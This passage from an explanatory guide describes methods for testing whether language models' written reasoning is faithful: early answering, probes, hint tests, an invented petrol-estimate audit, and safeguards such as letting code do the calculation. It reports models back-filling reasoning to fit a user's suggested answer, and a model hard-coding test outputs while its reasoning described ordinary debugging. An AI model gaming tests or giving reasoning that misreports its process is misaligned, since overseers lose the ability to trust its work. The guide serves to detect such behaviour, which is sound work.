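Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, found that a system built on GPT-5.1 with news search still broke such rules when it answered related questions separately. They compared several repairs, using the Brier score, the average squared error of the forecasts:

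| Repair | Change in error | Change in violations of the sum rules |
|---|---|---|
| Adjust the numbers to the nearest consistent set | −2.8% | −100% |
| Ask an untrained language model to reconcile them | +4.0% | −100% |
| Average ten runs of the same question | −6.6% | −42% |
| Train a model to reconcile them using the written reasoning | −9.3% | −86% |

Neither of the two repairs that removed every violation improved accuracy as much as the trained model did, and one made the forecasts worse. When the researchers withheld the written reasoning from the trained model, its improvement fell from 9.3 to 2.7 per cent. The reasoning therefore contained information that the final probabilities lacked, whether or not those probabilities came from the reasoning.

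Checks on belief updating ask whether a model changes its mind by the right amount. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, measured how likely a model was to write each of two options, such as Shakespeare or Jane Austen as a favourite author, before and after a piece of evidence, such as a liking for social observers. In separate runs, they measured how likely the model was to write the evidence after each option. From these they calculated

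expected update = log(likelihood ratio)
observed update = log(odds after) − log(odds before)

The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient is the correlation between the two over 6,460 cases. It ranged from 0.48 for a small GPT-2 model to 0.74 for Qwen 2.5 with 14.8 billion parameters, and generally rose with model size.

A high correlation does not rule out large errors, because a model that always moved its log odds exactly half as far as it should would still have a correlation of 1. The tester should therefore also report the slope of observed updates against expected ones, which would be 1 for perfect updating. The slope was 0.48 for the same Qwen model. At that rate, a poll with a likelihood ratio of 3 would raise a candidate's chance from 40 to 53 per cent instead of 67. Errors in the expected updates flatten the slope, so they may explain some of the shortfall. The study covered only models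 without further training as assistants, and it used the probabilities that models assign to words, which may differ from the percentages that a model writes.

None of these violations by itself shows that a forecast came before its reasons. To test that, the tester can compare the likelihoods a model gives in support of a forecast with those it gives when no forecast is requested. Suppose a model raises the candidate's chance of winning from 40 to 75 per cent, on the grounds that the poll result is 60 per cent likely if the candidate will win and 13 per cent likely if not. When asked only about the poll in new conversations, it gives 60 and 30 per cent. Those figures would raise the forecast only to 57 per cent. If the gap persists over many samples with the same wording, the model probably lowered the second likelihood to justify the 75.

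## Find out when the answer was formed

Comparing samples can show that a model repeatedly gives the same total, but not when it forms that total within a single reply. In a back-filled petrol estimate, the model forms the total before it generates the factors.

There are two ways to find out when a model formed its answer. Early answering means stopping the reasoning partway and asking for the answer, which requires control only over the text. Probing means testing whether the answer can be read from the model's internal activations before the model states it, which usually requires an open-weight model.

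### Stop the model and ask for the answer

1. Have the model write a complete reply, and split its reasoning into sentences.
2. Give the model the question with no reasoning, and start its reply with "The answer in litres is about". Collect 20 answers.
3. Put back the first sentence of the reasoning and collect 20 more answers. Then put back the first two sentences, the first three, and so on.
4. At each point, count how many answers match the final one within rounding.
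5. Find the earliest point after which nearly all of them match.

With a reasoning model, the tester must also insert the marker that ends the reasoning, or the model may carry on thinking.

Suppose a reply gives the three factors, multiplies them to get 960,000 litres, and adds a check: 200 filling stations selling 5,000 litres a day would also supply 1 million. Here are invented results for two models that both wrote this reply:

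| Reasoning kept | Model A: answers near 1 million | Model B: answers near 1 million |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 15% |
| Cars | 90% | 15% |
| Cars and distance | 95% | 30% |
| All three factors | 95% | 95% |
| Factors and product | 100% | 100% |
| Everything, including the check | 100% | 100% |

Model A can give its final total before it has written any factors. Back-filling would produce this result, but so would memorizing the total and still calculating it from the factors afterwards. Model B can't give the total until it has all three factors, so it probably didn't choose them to fit the total.

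Model B also writes text after its answer has stabilised, but that text is not back-filling, because the filling-station check could have exposed a mistake, even though it confirmed the result here. A model may not use such checks, however. In a LessWrong post, Zhao, Sun and colleagues describe altering the numbers that came before a model's self-check. In one example, the model rechecked its work correctly but did not use the result and gave a wrong answer.

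Early answering shows what a model can answer at a given point, which may differ from what it has already worked out, because forcing it to answer can itself trigger the calculation.

### How often the answer changes

*Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (Datta, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applied early answering after every sentence of reasoning. It tested four Qwen3 models with 4 to 30 billion parameters, and GPT-OSS-20B at two levels of reasoning effort. The table gives the range across these six setups for four kinds of task.

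| Task | Answer never changed | Reasoning written after the last change |
|---|---|---|
| Four-option multiple choice | 50–68% | 35–47% |
| Mathematics with mostly numeric answers | 8–31% | 25–51% |
| Writing a search query | 54–88% | 16–65% |
| Choosing a software tool | 87–99% | 24–53% |

The paper's title describes multiple-choice answers much better than numerical ones. Qwen3-4B changed its answer on 81 per cent of the 500 mathematics problems but on almost none of the 1,000 tool choices. The abstract's figure of 32 per cent averages over both sets, so it is weighted towards the tool choices. Multiple-choice answers are also more likely to match by chance, because a random guess among four options matches the final answer a quarter of the time.

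The last column apparently leaves out replies in which the answer never changed. Qwen3-4B kept its first answer on 98 per cent of tool choices, so its figure in that column could not be as low as 41 per cent if those replies counted as 100 per cent. The column therefore describes answers that the model reached partway through its reasoning, like model B's. In these replies, the reasoning before the last change led up to a real change of answer, and the reasoning after it may contain checks, second methods or padding. On harder tests, including Humanity's Last Exam, 32 to 67 per cent of the reasoning came after the last change.

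Datta and colleagues treat this later text as largely redundant. They trained a probe to detect when Qwen3-4B's current answer would be its final one, and stopped the model at that point. This saved 500 tokens per query and lowered accuracy by less than 2 per cent. Saving 1,000 tokens on the mathematics problems lowered accuracy by about 4 per cent, so the later text does occasionally correct an answer.

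Forced answers are also unstable. On the mathematics problems, the models briefly switched to another answer and back again three to six times per reply. Datta and colleagues therefore also report results that count a new answer only once it has lasted several sentences. The share of answers that never changed then rises to 13–38 per cent for mathematics and 59–73 per cent for multiple choice. Someone testing an estimate can guard against brief switches by collecting many answers at each point, and should compare complete numbers. Datta and colleagues recorded only the most probable token, which was enough for their short answers but might not distinguish 1 million from 1.9 million.

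### Early confidence and flawed reasoning

In *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning*, Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2026) examined whether reasoning is worse after a model settles on its answer early. They stopped each chain of thought from two 32-billion-parameter models at 11 evenly spaced points, forced an answer at each point, and measured how often it agreed with the final one. They counted a rank correlation below 0.4 between this agreement and the position in the text as premature confidence. A separate model, o3-mini, checked the reasoning for flaws such as contradictions and unsupported conclusions.

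| Questions | Flaws per reply, premature | Flaws per reply, gradual |
|---|---|---|
| CSQA (common sense) | 0.47 | 0.17 |
| LSAT (legal reasoning) | 5.84 | 4.36 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 2.78 | 2.50 |
| MuSR (multi-step stories) | 1.14 | 1.05 |

The relative difference is large only for the common-sense questions. Wrong answers alone don't explain it, because it remains among correct replies. At a slightly higher cut-off, 12.5 per cent of the correct premature replies had a flaw, compared with 3.7 per cent of the correct gradual ones.

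One common-sense question asked what a man might *not* like. The model wrote that he would probably like the "control model" option, which counted against that option, and then answered "manual". Gai and colleagues' checker classed this as a conclusion that contradicts the reasoning. At every point where they stopped the model, at least 92 per cent of its answers were already "manual".

However, a rank correlation is a poor measure of early commitment. If agreement rises from 95 to 100 per cent in small steps, the correlation is 1, and the reply counts as gradual even though the answer was nearly fixed from the start. The initial level of agreement is a better measure for testing an estimate.

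Gai and colleagues also studied Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, 467, 55 and 524 can make 936 as (467 + 524) − 55. One model had learned during training to give the equation with no reasoning. When the researchers asked it to write out its thinking, it solved 59 of 100 puzzles and made 169 reasoning errors. A model that normally wrote its reasoning solved 98 and made 2 errors. Reasoning written on request can therefore be much worse than reasoning a model writes by habit, although the two models also differed in their training.

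For Countdown, the researchers measured agreement with the correct answer instead of the model's own. Their training score weights early agreement positively and late agreement negatively:

score = 0.5c₁ + 0.3c₂ + 0.1c₃ − 0.1c₄ − 0.3c₅ − 0.5c₆

Here c₁ to c₆ are the shares of forced answers that are correct at six points. A model scores 0 if it is right from the start or if it is never right. On the harder puzzles, a normally trained model scored −0.018 and solved only 19 per cent, so most of what looked like premature confidence was probably failure to solve the puzzles. This undermines Gai and colleagues' claim that models commit earlier as arithmetic gets harder.

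Penalising a high score during training raised accuracy on those puzzles from 19 to 61 per cent. Part of the gain could come from rewarding partial progress in failed attempts, but accuracy still rose by 24 percentage points when Gai and colleagues applied the penalty only to correct replies. This suggests that discouraging early answers can improve a small model's reasoning, even though the score is an imperfect measure of early commitment.

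### Train a probe to read the coming answer

A probe can look for an answer without making the model state it. The procedure is:

1. Collect hundreds of questions of the same kind, along with the model's complete replies.
2. Record the model's activations at the last token before each reply begins.
3. Label each record with the model's eventual answer, whether or not it was correct.
4. Train the probe on some questions and test it on others.
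5. Repeat this with activations from later points in the reasoning, to see where the probe's accuracy rises.

If the probe succeeds on new questions, the activations contain information that predicts the answer. For petrol estimates, a tester could use many cities and have the probe predict whether the model's total will exceed 1 million litres. But totals mostly follow a city's size, so a probe could succeed by detecting size alone. The tester should compare the probe's accuracy with that of a prediction based only on population.

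A pre-reasoning probe also can't explain why replies to the same prompt differ, because the model's activations before it writes its first word are essentially the same every time. If 20 replies to one prompt give totals from 500,000 to 2 million litres, the model had not fully fixed its answer before it started to write.

### Answers that probes find before the reasoning

Cox and colleagues' steering experiment, which produced the false claim that Messi plays basketball, began with probes of this kind. They tested five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on yes-or-no questions. They recorded activations at the colon in "Let's think step by step:", averaged them separately for questions the model answered yes and those it answered no, and used the difference between the two averages as a direction. The closer a new question's activations lay to that direction, the more the probe favoured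 yes.

They scored each probe by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case. Guessing gives 0.5. The accuracies below are averages over the five models.

| Questions | AUC before reasoning | Accuracy without → with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Is there an anachronism? | 0.99–1.00 | 78% → 80% |
| Is this behaviour acceptable? | 0.99–1.00 | 86% → 86% |
| Is this sentence about sport plausible? | 0.81–0.96 | 72% → 82% |
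| Does this order follow from the clues? | 0.69–0.88 | 69% → 78% |

The probes worked best where reasoning barely improved accuracy. Replacing the reasoning with an ellipsis changed at most 20 per cent of answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task.

Yet an answer that a probe can predict in advance may still change if the reasoning changes. When Cox and colleagues replaced the reasoning with a version that supported the opposite answer, 52 to 78 per cent of the answers about anachronisms changed, even though the probes were almost perfect on these questions.

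To test whether the direction affected the answer, the researchers added it to the activations while the model wrote. This reversed the answer often, and more often than adding a random direction of the same size. Larger random directions changed more answers, up to about half, as would be expected if they left the model guessing between yes and no.

In a random sample of 200 reversed answers, a judging model found that 47 had only invented premises, 40 had only a conclusion that didn't follow from the premises, and 108 had both faults. It classed the other 5 as sound, although the answers were wrong. Replies with both faults became more common as the push got stronger, so some of them probably reflect general damage to the model's reasoning.

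Cox and colleagues argue that the faulty conclusions count against the idea that steering works by changing the reasoning, because the premises stayed true while the answer changed. But they also steered the activations while the model was writing the answer, so the steering may have acted directly on the final word. Stopping the steering just before the answer would distinguish between these explanations.

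The results were weaker for GPT-OSS 20B, the only reasoning model in the study. Its probes had lower AUCs than those of the other models on everything except anachronisms, where they were still above 0.9. Steering had almost no effect, even on anachronisms. The researchers suggest that reasoning models rely more on what they write, but the steering method may not suit this model.

### Arithmetic worked out during the reasoning

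Cox and colleagues' questions involved no arithmetic. Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, used problems such as

A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, A = ?

The model wrote out B = 5 and then A = 6. The letters and numbers varied at random, so the models could not rely on memorized answers. Every value was a single digit, and the models solved nearly all the problems.

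The researchers trained a separate probe for each combination of token position, layer and letter on 10,000 problems, then tested it on 2,000 others. They counted a value as present once a probe could identify it with more than 90 per cent accuracy. Before Qwen2.5-7B began writing, the best probe accuracy was 50.5 per cent for B and 17.9 per cent for A. Accuracy passed 90 per cent only when the model reached "B = 5" for B and "A = 6" for A.

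Eight other models, with 3 to 34 billion parameters, followed the same order. Before the reasoning, accuracy for A was 17.8 to 18.6 per cent in seven of the nine models. Such similar figures suggest that the probes were doing little more than predicting the most common digit. Accuracy for B ranged from 29 to 67 per cent, so some models had partly computed the single addition in advance.

An earlier version of *Think-to-Talk or Talk-to-Think?* (Kudo, Aoki and colleagues, 2024) reported that models solve single-step parts before the chain of thought begins and multi-step calculations during it. The published version concludes that models have not derived an answer when they finish reading the problem, and that they compute the intermediate results as they write. It also uses different arithmetic expressions in the training and test problems, because a probe that has seen "2 + 3" in training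 can learn to associate those symbols with 5 even if the model hasn't added them. That precaution may explain why the claim about single steps disappeared, but the figures for B suggest that neither version is quite right about them.

The researchers used activation patching to find out which parts of the text the answer depended on. They stored the activations from one problem and inserted them into the model's run on another, a few layers and one equation at a time. Inserting activations from the written steps, but not from the original question, could switch the final answer to the first problem's answer. The last steps had the most influence, which fits the earlier experiments in which models copied the last number they had written.

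Kudo and colleagues use "faithful" in a narrower sense than a reader might expect. They tested whether the final answer depends on the written steps, and explicitly set aside whether something earlier shaped those steps. Their problems left the model no values to choose, because the equations fix every one. In the petrol estimate, the model has to choose the distance. It could choose 30 km to reach a predetermined total and then calculate the product step by step, as the models in their study did.

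### Why the findings differ

Whether the model needs written steps explains much of the difference. It can often spot an anachronism on first reading, but it needs the value of B before it can find A. Similarly, Garcia's small model could rarely answer a school word problem when stopped after its first step. Even among Cox and colleagues' tasks, the answer was hardest to predict for the ordering puzzles, where reasoning helped most.

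Difficulty depends on the model as well as the question. Gai and colleagues found that premature confidence increased with model size in base versions of Qwen3, before any reinforcement learning, across models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. The test used multiple-choice chemistry questions, and a larger model may recognise more of the answers.

An early match is stronger evidence when the answer is a number than when it is yes or no. A model can answer a yes-or-no question from a general impression, and even a poor guess is often right, whereas a number has far more possible values. If a model that is forced to answer at once gives 960,000 litres and later calculates exactly 960,000, the match is unlikely to be chance.

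A petrol estimate could behave like either group, depending on whether the model has memorised the total. Asking "Is it more than 1 million litres?" instead of "How much is it?" may also lead the model to form its answer early. A tester should therefore run early answering on the exact wording of the question being tested, rather than rely on an average from other tasks.

### Detecting a hint's influence before and after writing

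Researchers can also use probes to look for the influence of a suggested answer. *Catching rationalization in the act* (Mirtaheri and Belkin, 2026) tested three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions, with and without hints. Each hint appeared as an expert's opinion, an earlier answer attributed to the model, or a label in the question's metadata.

Mirtaheri and Belkin called a reply "motivated" if the model switched to the hinted answer, "aligned" if it gave that answer with or without the hint, and "resistant" if it kept a different answer. Motivated replies were most frequent on common-sense questions, and resistant replies were most frequent on algebra questions. A reader can recognise a resistant reply from its answer, but motivated and aligned replies both give the hinted answer. They also removed replies that mentioned the hint, which made the remaining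 ones harder to tell apart.

They compared their probes with a GPT-5-nano monitor, which read the whole prompt, the reasoning and the answer, and judged whether the model would have answered differently without the hint. Probes that used activations from before the reasoning did about as well as the monitor. Probes that used activations from the end of the reasoning did better, clearly for Qwen and Gemma and by a smaller margin for Llama.

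A probe run before the reasoning can't use the final answer to rule out resistant replies. When the probes had to distinguish motivated replies from all the others, their AUCs ranged from 0.65 to 0.82. A probe at that level can flag replies for a closer look, but it would misclassify many individual replies. The comparison also depends on the monitor, because GPT-5-nano is a small model and a stronger model might detect more in the same text.

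If trained on estimates, such a probe could indicate that the user's 3 million litres is likely to affect a petrol estimate, but not which factor changed. The hint test shows the changed factor directly, and in the cosine example the attribution graph also showed the division that produced the number.

### When a probe can read an answer that the model doesn't use

Mirtaheri and Belkin's experiment also shows why finding information inside a model is not enough to show that it determined the answer. At the end of the reasoning, their probes identified the option the hint had suggested more than 86 per cent of the time for Qwen and Gemma. They could do this even when the model had rejected the hint and given a different answer. Mirtaheri and Belkin leave open whether the features behind their main results cause motivated reasoning or only accompany it.

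The hint was also easier to detect at some points in the reasoning than at others. In one set of tests with Qwen, a probe at layer 20 identified the hinted option 99 per cent of the time at the start of the reasoning and 95 per cent near the end, but in the middle its accuracy was close to the 25 per cent expected by chance. A tester who examined only the middle could have concluded that the model had discarded the hint.

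A failed probe is also inconclusive because the probe may be too simple to detect the answer. Kudo and colleagues used linear probes, which can detect an answer only if the activations encode it in a fairly simple way. Mirtaheri and Belkin's non-linear probes outperformed linear ones on their task. A more flexible probe might therefore detect an answer that a linear one misses, but it could also more easily compute the answer itself.

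Changing the activations gives stronger evidence of cause, but a large change may put the model in a state it would never reach on its own. In Cox and colleagues' experiments, larger changes left more replies without a readable answer. If a model invents a premise after such a change, we know it can rationalize an answer, but not how often it normally does so.

Anthropic already reads models' internal activity outside experiments. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, dated 3 December 2026, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic writes that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, and that the company's interpretability team is moving to safety work that can produce results within 18 months. Lindsey reports more success with tools that translate internal activity into text. Anthropic is basing production monitors on these tools, but Lindsey writes that they are not yet reliable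 enough to be the main safeguard.

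## Combine the tests into a verdict

The result of each of the five tests fits more than one explanation, so a tester has to interpret the results together. The table lists the results to expect from numbers-first reasoning, back-filling, a common cause (the question prompted the numbers and the answer separately) and an ordinary calculation error.

| Test | Numbers first | Back-filling | Common cause | Slip |
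|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recompute the answer | Match | Usually a match | Rough match or mismatch | Mismatch |
| Edit a number and delete the later text | Answer follows | Answer stays, another number compensates, or answer follows | Answer stays | Answer follows, give or take a new slip |
| Change the suggested answer | Numbers stay the same | Numbers move | Numbers stay the same, though the answer may move | Numbers stay the same |
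| Compare samples | Answers vary with the products | Numbers offset one another | Answers don't vary with the products | Answers vary with the products, apart from slips |
| Make the model answer early | Total settles after the last factor | Total is there from the start | Total is there from the start | Total settles after the last factor |

Recomputation can't distinguish "numbers first" from careful back-filling, because the recomputed result matches the answer in both cases. If the answer changes to match an edited number, that fits "numbers first" and a slip, and it also fits back-filling if the tester deleted the total that the model was working towards. A total that is present from the start fits back-filling and common cause equally well. Three of the four explanations predict that a hint won't change the numbers, so the hint test is most informative when a number does change.

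Only recomputation separates numbers first from a slip. A model that fails it but passes the other four tests has probably just miscalculated.

These predictions don't always hold, because a model that works from its numbers may also have memorised the total, and a model that back-fills may choose numbers to fit a total of its own.

### An audit of one petrol estimate

All the results in this audit are invented. A user asks how much petrol the city's cars burn in a day and adds, "I'd guess about 1.5 million litres." The model says that 400,000 cars each drive 45 km a day and burn 0.08 litres per km. It answers "about 1.4 million litres" and doesn't mention the user's guess.

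The recomputed answer is 1.44 million litres, so the reply passes the arithmetic check.

For the edit test, the tester changes 45 km to 30 km, deletes the text after it and has the model continue 50 times. The user's guess stays in the prompt. In 41 continuations the answer falls to about 960,000 litres, which is what multiplying the numbers now gives. In 5 the model changes the distance back to 45 km, and in 4 it keeps 30 km but raises fuel use to 0.12 litres per km, which brings the answer back to 1.44 million. Fifty continuations of the unedited text all give about 1.4 million.

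How precise is 41 out of 50? The Wilson interval is a standard way to put a range around a share. With p = 41/50 = 0.82, n = 50 and z = 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence,

centre = (p + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n) = 0.797
half-width = z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²) / (1 + z²/n) = 0.105

The range is therefore about 0.69 to 0.90. The more familiar formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), gives 0.71 to 0.93, but it is unreliable when p is near 0 or 1. For 50 out of 50, it gives a range of zero width, while Wilson's formula gives 0.93 to 1.

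Next, the tester changes the user's guess and collects 20 replies for each version. The medians are:

| Suggested total | Cars | km per day | Litres per km | Recomputed answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 400,000 | 30 | 0.08 | 960,000 |
| 750,000 | 400,000 | 25 | 0.08 | 800,000 |
| 1.5 million | 400,000 | 45 | 0.08 | 1.44 million |
| 3 million | 400,000 | 80 | 0.08 | 2.56 million |

The distance has a slope of 0.84 against the suggested total, and the other two factors have slopes of 0. The tester then says the totals came from a random-number generator. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) also uses this control. The lowest and highest suggestions still give distances of 27 and 70 km, a slope of 0.69, so the model responds to a random number almost as strongly as to a person's guess.

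To rule out simple anchoring, the tester asks how many days a car takes to cover 900 km. The model outputs 30 days without the guess and 20 days with it, which is consistent with working backwards from the total to get a distance.

When the tester asks only for the distance, the model outputs 30 km, and the variance test shows no offsetting once the guess is removed from the prompt. When the tester keeps the guess in the prompt and asks for an immediate total, 14 of 20 replies are close to 1.5 million, so that figure could have been available to the model before it wrote any factors.

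### Why the verdict is mixed

A slip would have produced a mismatch, but there was none. The common-cause explanation predicts that the answer will stay at 1.4 million after the edit, but it fell in 41 of 50 trials. The numbers-first explanation predicts the same distance whatever the user guesses, but the distance ranged from 25 to 80 km.

The response to the edit and the stated answer both suggest that the model was not working backward from the user's 1.5 million. A model doing that would have compensated for the edit, which it could have done by raising fuel use, as it did in 4 trials. The stated answer is also 1.4 million, the product of the rounded numbers, rather than 1.5 million. Back-filling could still explain the distance, because reaching 1.5 million with the other two factors requires 46.9 km, which a model might well round to 45.

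The suggestion therefore most likely led the model to produce a distance that fit it, and the model then used that distance to get its answer. This is the best explanation of the results rather than a direct observation, because the edit test can't prove that the original 45 km affected the answer exactly as the inserted 30 km did.

To correct the estimate, the user can keep the car and fuel figures and change the distance back to 30 km, which gives a total of 960,000 litres. The model's 1.4 million is not evidence for the guess of 1.5 million.

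### What each level of access allows

| Access | Tests available | What the petrol audit could establish |
|---|---|---|
| Text alone | Recompute, change the suggestion, ask for each number separately, ask for an immediate answer | The distance and the total both move with the suggestion |
| Control of the reasoning text | Also edit numbers, cut the reasoning short, ask again from the finished reasoning | The answer also follows the distance |
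| Model weights | Also train probes, alter activations, trace features | Possibly where the 1.5 million influenced the choice of 45 km |

Somov and colleagues point out that edit tests need full control over the reasoning text, which most closed models do not allow. The hint test needs only text, so anyone who can chat with the model can find the most important fault in this estimate.

### One answer or a whole task

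The interval of 0.69 to 0.90 applies only to continuations of one reply after one edit, so it doesn't show how often the model's petrol estimates depend on their intermediate numbers, or how often its estimates do in general.

A tester can reach a verdict on a single case by running the same model with and without one piece of information. Christian and Mazor (2026) note in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* that nobody can do this with a person. In their results for 60 disputes between a user and someone else, GPT-4.1 favoured the user on average, but this average hides a minority of cases in which it leaned against the user.

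For a rate, the tester has to audit many questions, because repeated trials on one question resemble one another. Fortuna and Bertalanič measured this resemblance for errors in Fermi estimates. For the median model, the question accounted for 90.6 per cent of the variance in error, so 30 answers to one question were worth about 1.1 independent ones. The same formula applies to edits:

effective number = total trials / (1 + (trials per question − 1) × correlation)

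Suppose the 50 trials had been 10 edits on each of 5 questions, and the results for the same question correlated at 0.5. The effective number of trials would be 50 / 5.5, or about 9, and the interval for the same 82 per cent would widen to about 49 to 95 per cent. Testing 50 questions with one edit each would give a much narrower interval from the same number of trials.

A test that reveals a trend across many replies also may not identify the faulty ones. Shen and colleagues measured how well various methods picked out the individual chains that their experts had called unfaithful. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged chains that were unfaithful with the share of unfaithful chains that the method caught. Depending on the model and the questions, inserting mistakes scored between 15 and 67 out of 100, early answering between 11 and 63, and random guessing between 10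 and 47.

A judge model that read the whole chain scored higher (42 to 79), but the comparison favours it because the experts also based their labels on reading the text. Inserting mistakes worked best on algebra, where later steps depend on earlier ones. Estimates made by multiplying factors are similar, so an edit test may work better on them than it did overall.

### Let code do the final calculation

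The main safeguard is to have the model supply the numbers and the rule for combining them, and have ordinary code apply the rule. The idea dates from 2022, when Gao, Madaan and colleagues, in *PAL*, had Codex, an OpenAI code model, answer school word problems by writing short Python programs, which an interpreter then ran. The worked examples in the prompt contained no final answers. This method solved 72 per cent of GSM8K problems, compared with 66 per cent for written reasoning.

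The gap between programs and written reasoning widened when Gao and colleagues replaced one number in each question with a random integer of up to seven digits. The model then solved 61 per cent of the problems with programs and only 23 per cent with written reasoning. In 16 of the 25 pairs they compared, it wrote nearly the same reasoning for the small and large numbers, so most of these failures look like arithmetic errors rather than back-filled reasoning. *Program of Thoughts Prompting* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2022) also had the model write programs for a computer to run, and reported an average gain of around 12 per cent on mathematical and financial questions.

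These two projects aimed at accuracy, while *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues, 2023) aimed at faithfulness. In its method, the model translates a question into a program and a solver runs it, so the answer has to follow from the program. When Lyu and colleagues removed the solver and let the model state the answer itself, accuracy on GSM8K dropped by 50.8 percentage points. The same guarantee explains why most gaps nearly vanished when Somov and colleagues had a tool apply the rule.

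The guarantee covers only what happens after the program is written. Lyu and colleagues say that how the model writes the program remains opaque. One of their examples asks whether a pear would sink in water. The program compares two densities, but the model supplies both from memory. A model already inclined to answer "no" could write too low a density for the pear, and the solver would then return "no".

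This is less likely in school problems because the question supplies the inputs. In the audited petrol estimate, the model supplied all three inputs. Code would have multiplied 400,000 × 45 × 0.08 and returned 1.44 million litres. The total would then follow from the distance in every trial, instead of in 41 of 50, but the distance would still come from the user's guess.

AI agents now routinely run code. *Code as Agent Harness*, a 2026 survey, describes the usual arrangement, in which the model proposes a procedure and the surrounding software executes it and feeds the results into later reasoning. Someone still has to read the program, because an interpreter also runs badly formulated programs, as *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) warns.

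A program can return a stored answer instead of calculating it. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) reports coding experiments in which the small model Gemma3-4B wrote programs that passed the visible tests by looking up the expected outputs, while its reasoning described ordinary debugging. In the petrol example, such a program would define three factors and then return 1,500,000 without using them. A tester can catch this by changing a factor in the program and checking whether the output changes.

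The user should also take the total directly from the program's output. *CodeV* (2025) describes "decorative" tool use in image-reasoning models, where a tool call appears in the reasoning but the answer doesn't depend on it. Feeding results back to the model gives it another way to back-fill, because after seeing 960,000 it could change 30 km to 45 km and run the program again. Logging every run makes such changes visible.

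### Keep the answer away from the numbers

Code can't make the distance independent of the total, but separate conversations can. Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, tested this on 1,200 multiple-choice questions with an Anthropic model from the Claude 1.3 period. They measured how much accuracy fell when the user suggested a wrong answer:

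| Method | Accuracy without a suggestion | Fall with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chain of thought | 86.0% | 21.3 points |
| Sub-questions in one conversation | 85.6% | 29.1 points |
| Sub-questions in separate conversations | 81.8% | 9.2 points |

Splitting the question helped only when the model answered each part without the rest in its context. Some of the remaining 9.2 points may come from the final step, where the model is given the original question again and can ignore answers that don't fit the suggestion. An estimate with a fixed formula can avoid that step, because code combines the numbers.

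Separation lowered accuracy by about 4 points here, and the calculator arrangement that Fortuna and Bertalanič tested also made estimates worse. Asking for several estimates in one reply is a poor alternative, since each estimate can influence the next. In one of Jhang's experiments, asking the model to weight its candidate estimates raised the average error on Bayes' rule problems by 2.75 percentage points.

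Telling a model to ignore a suggestion is much less reliable than withholding it. Christian and Mazor asked two models for yes-or-no decisions about people, with and without stating their race and gender. Asking GPT-4.1 to answer as if it hadn't been given these details reduced some average differences between groups, but moved its individual answers further from those it gave when the details were left out. The average gap between these two sets of answers grew from 3.85 to 9.24 on a log-odds scale.

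Showing the model a blind reply, from a fresh copy that had never seen the details, brought its answers much closer to the blind ones. In the disputes, however, Christian and Mazor found that GPT-4.1 still accepted the blind verdict more often when it favoured the user (83 per cent of the time) than when it didn't (76 per cent). Using the blind number directly is therefore safer than asking the model to approve it.

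The total should also come last. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) uses this order for models that mark students' work. The judge model is given the student's reasoning without the final answer, and writes its own reasoning before its verdict. A form for estimates can include the factors and omit the total, since code will compute it. This prevents the model from fitting the factors to a total already written on the form, though its hidden reasoning may still contain one.

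For the petrol question, the safeguards combine as follows:

1. Fix the formula, the units and the definition of "car" before asking for any numbers.
2. Ask for each factor in new conversations, about 20 times, without mentioning petrol or any total.
3. Have code multiply the medians, and keep the program and its output.
4. Only then compare the product with the user's 1.5 million litres.
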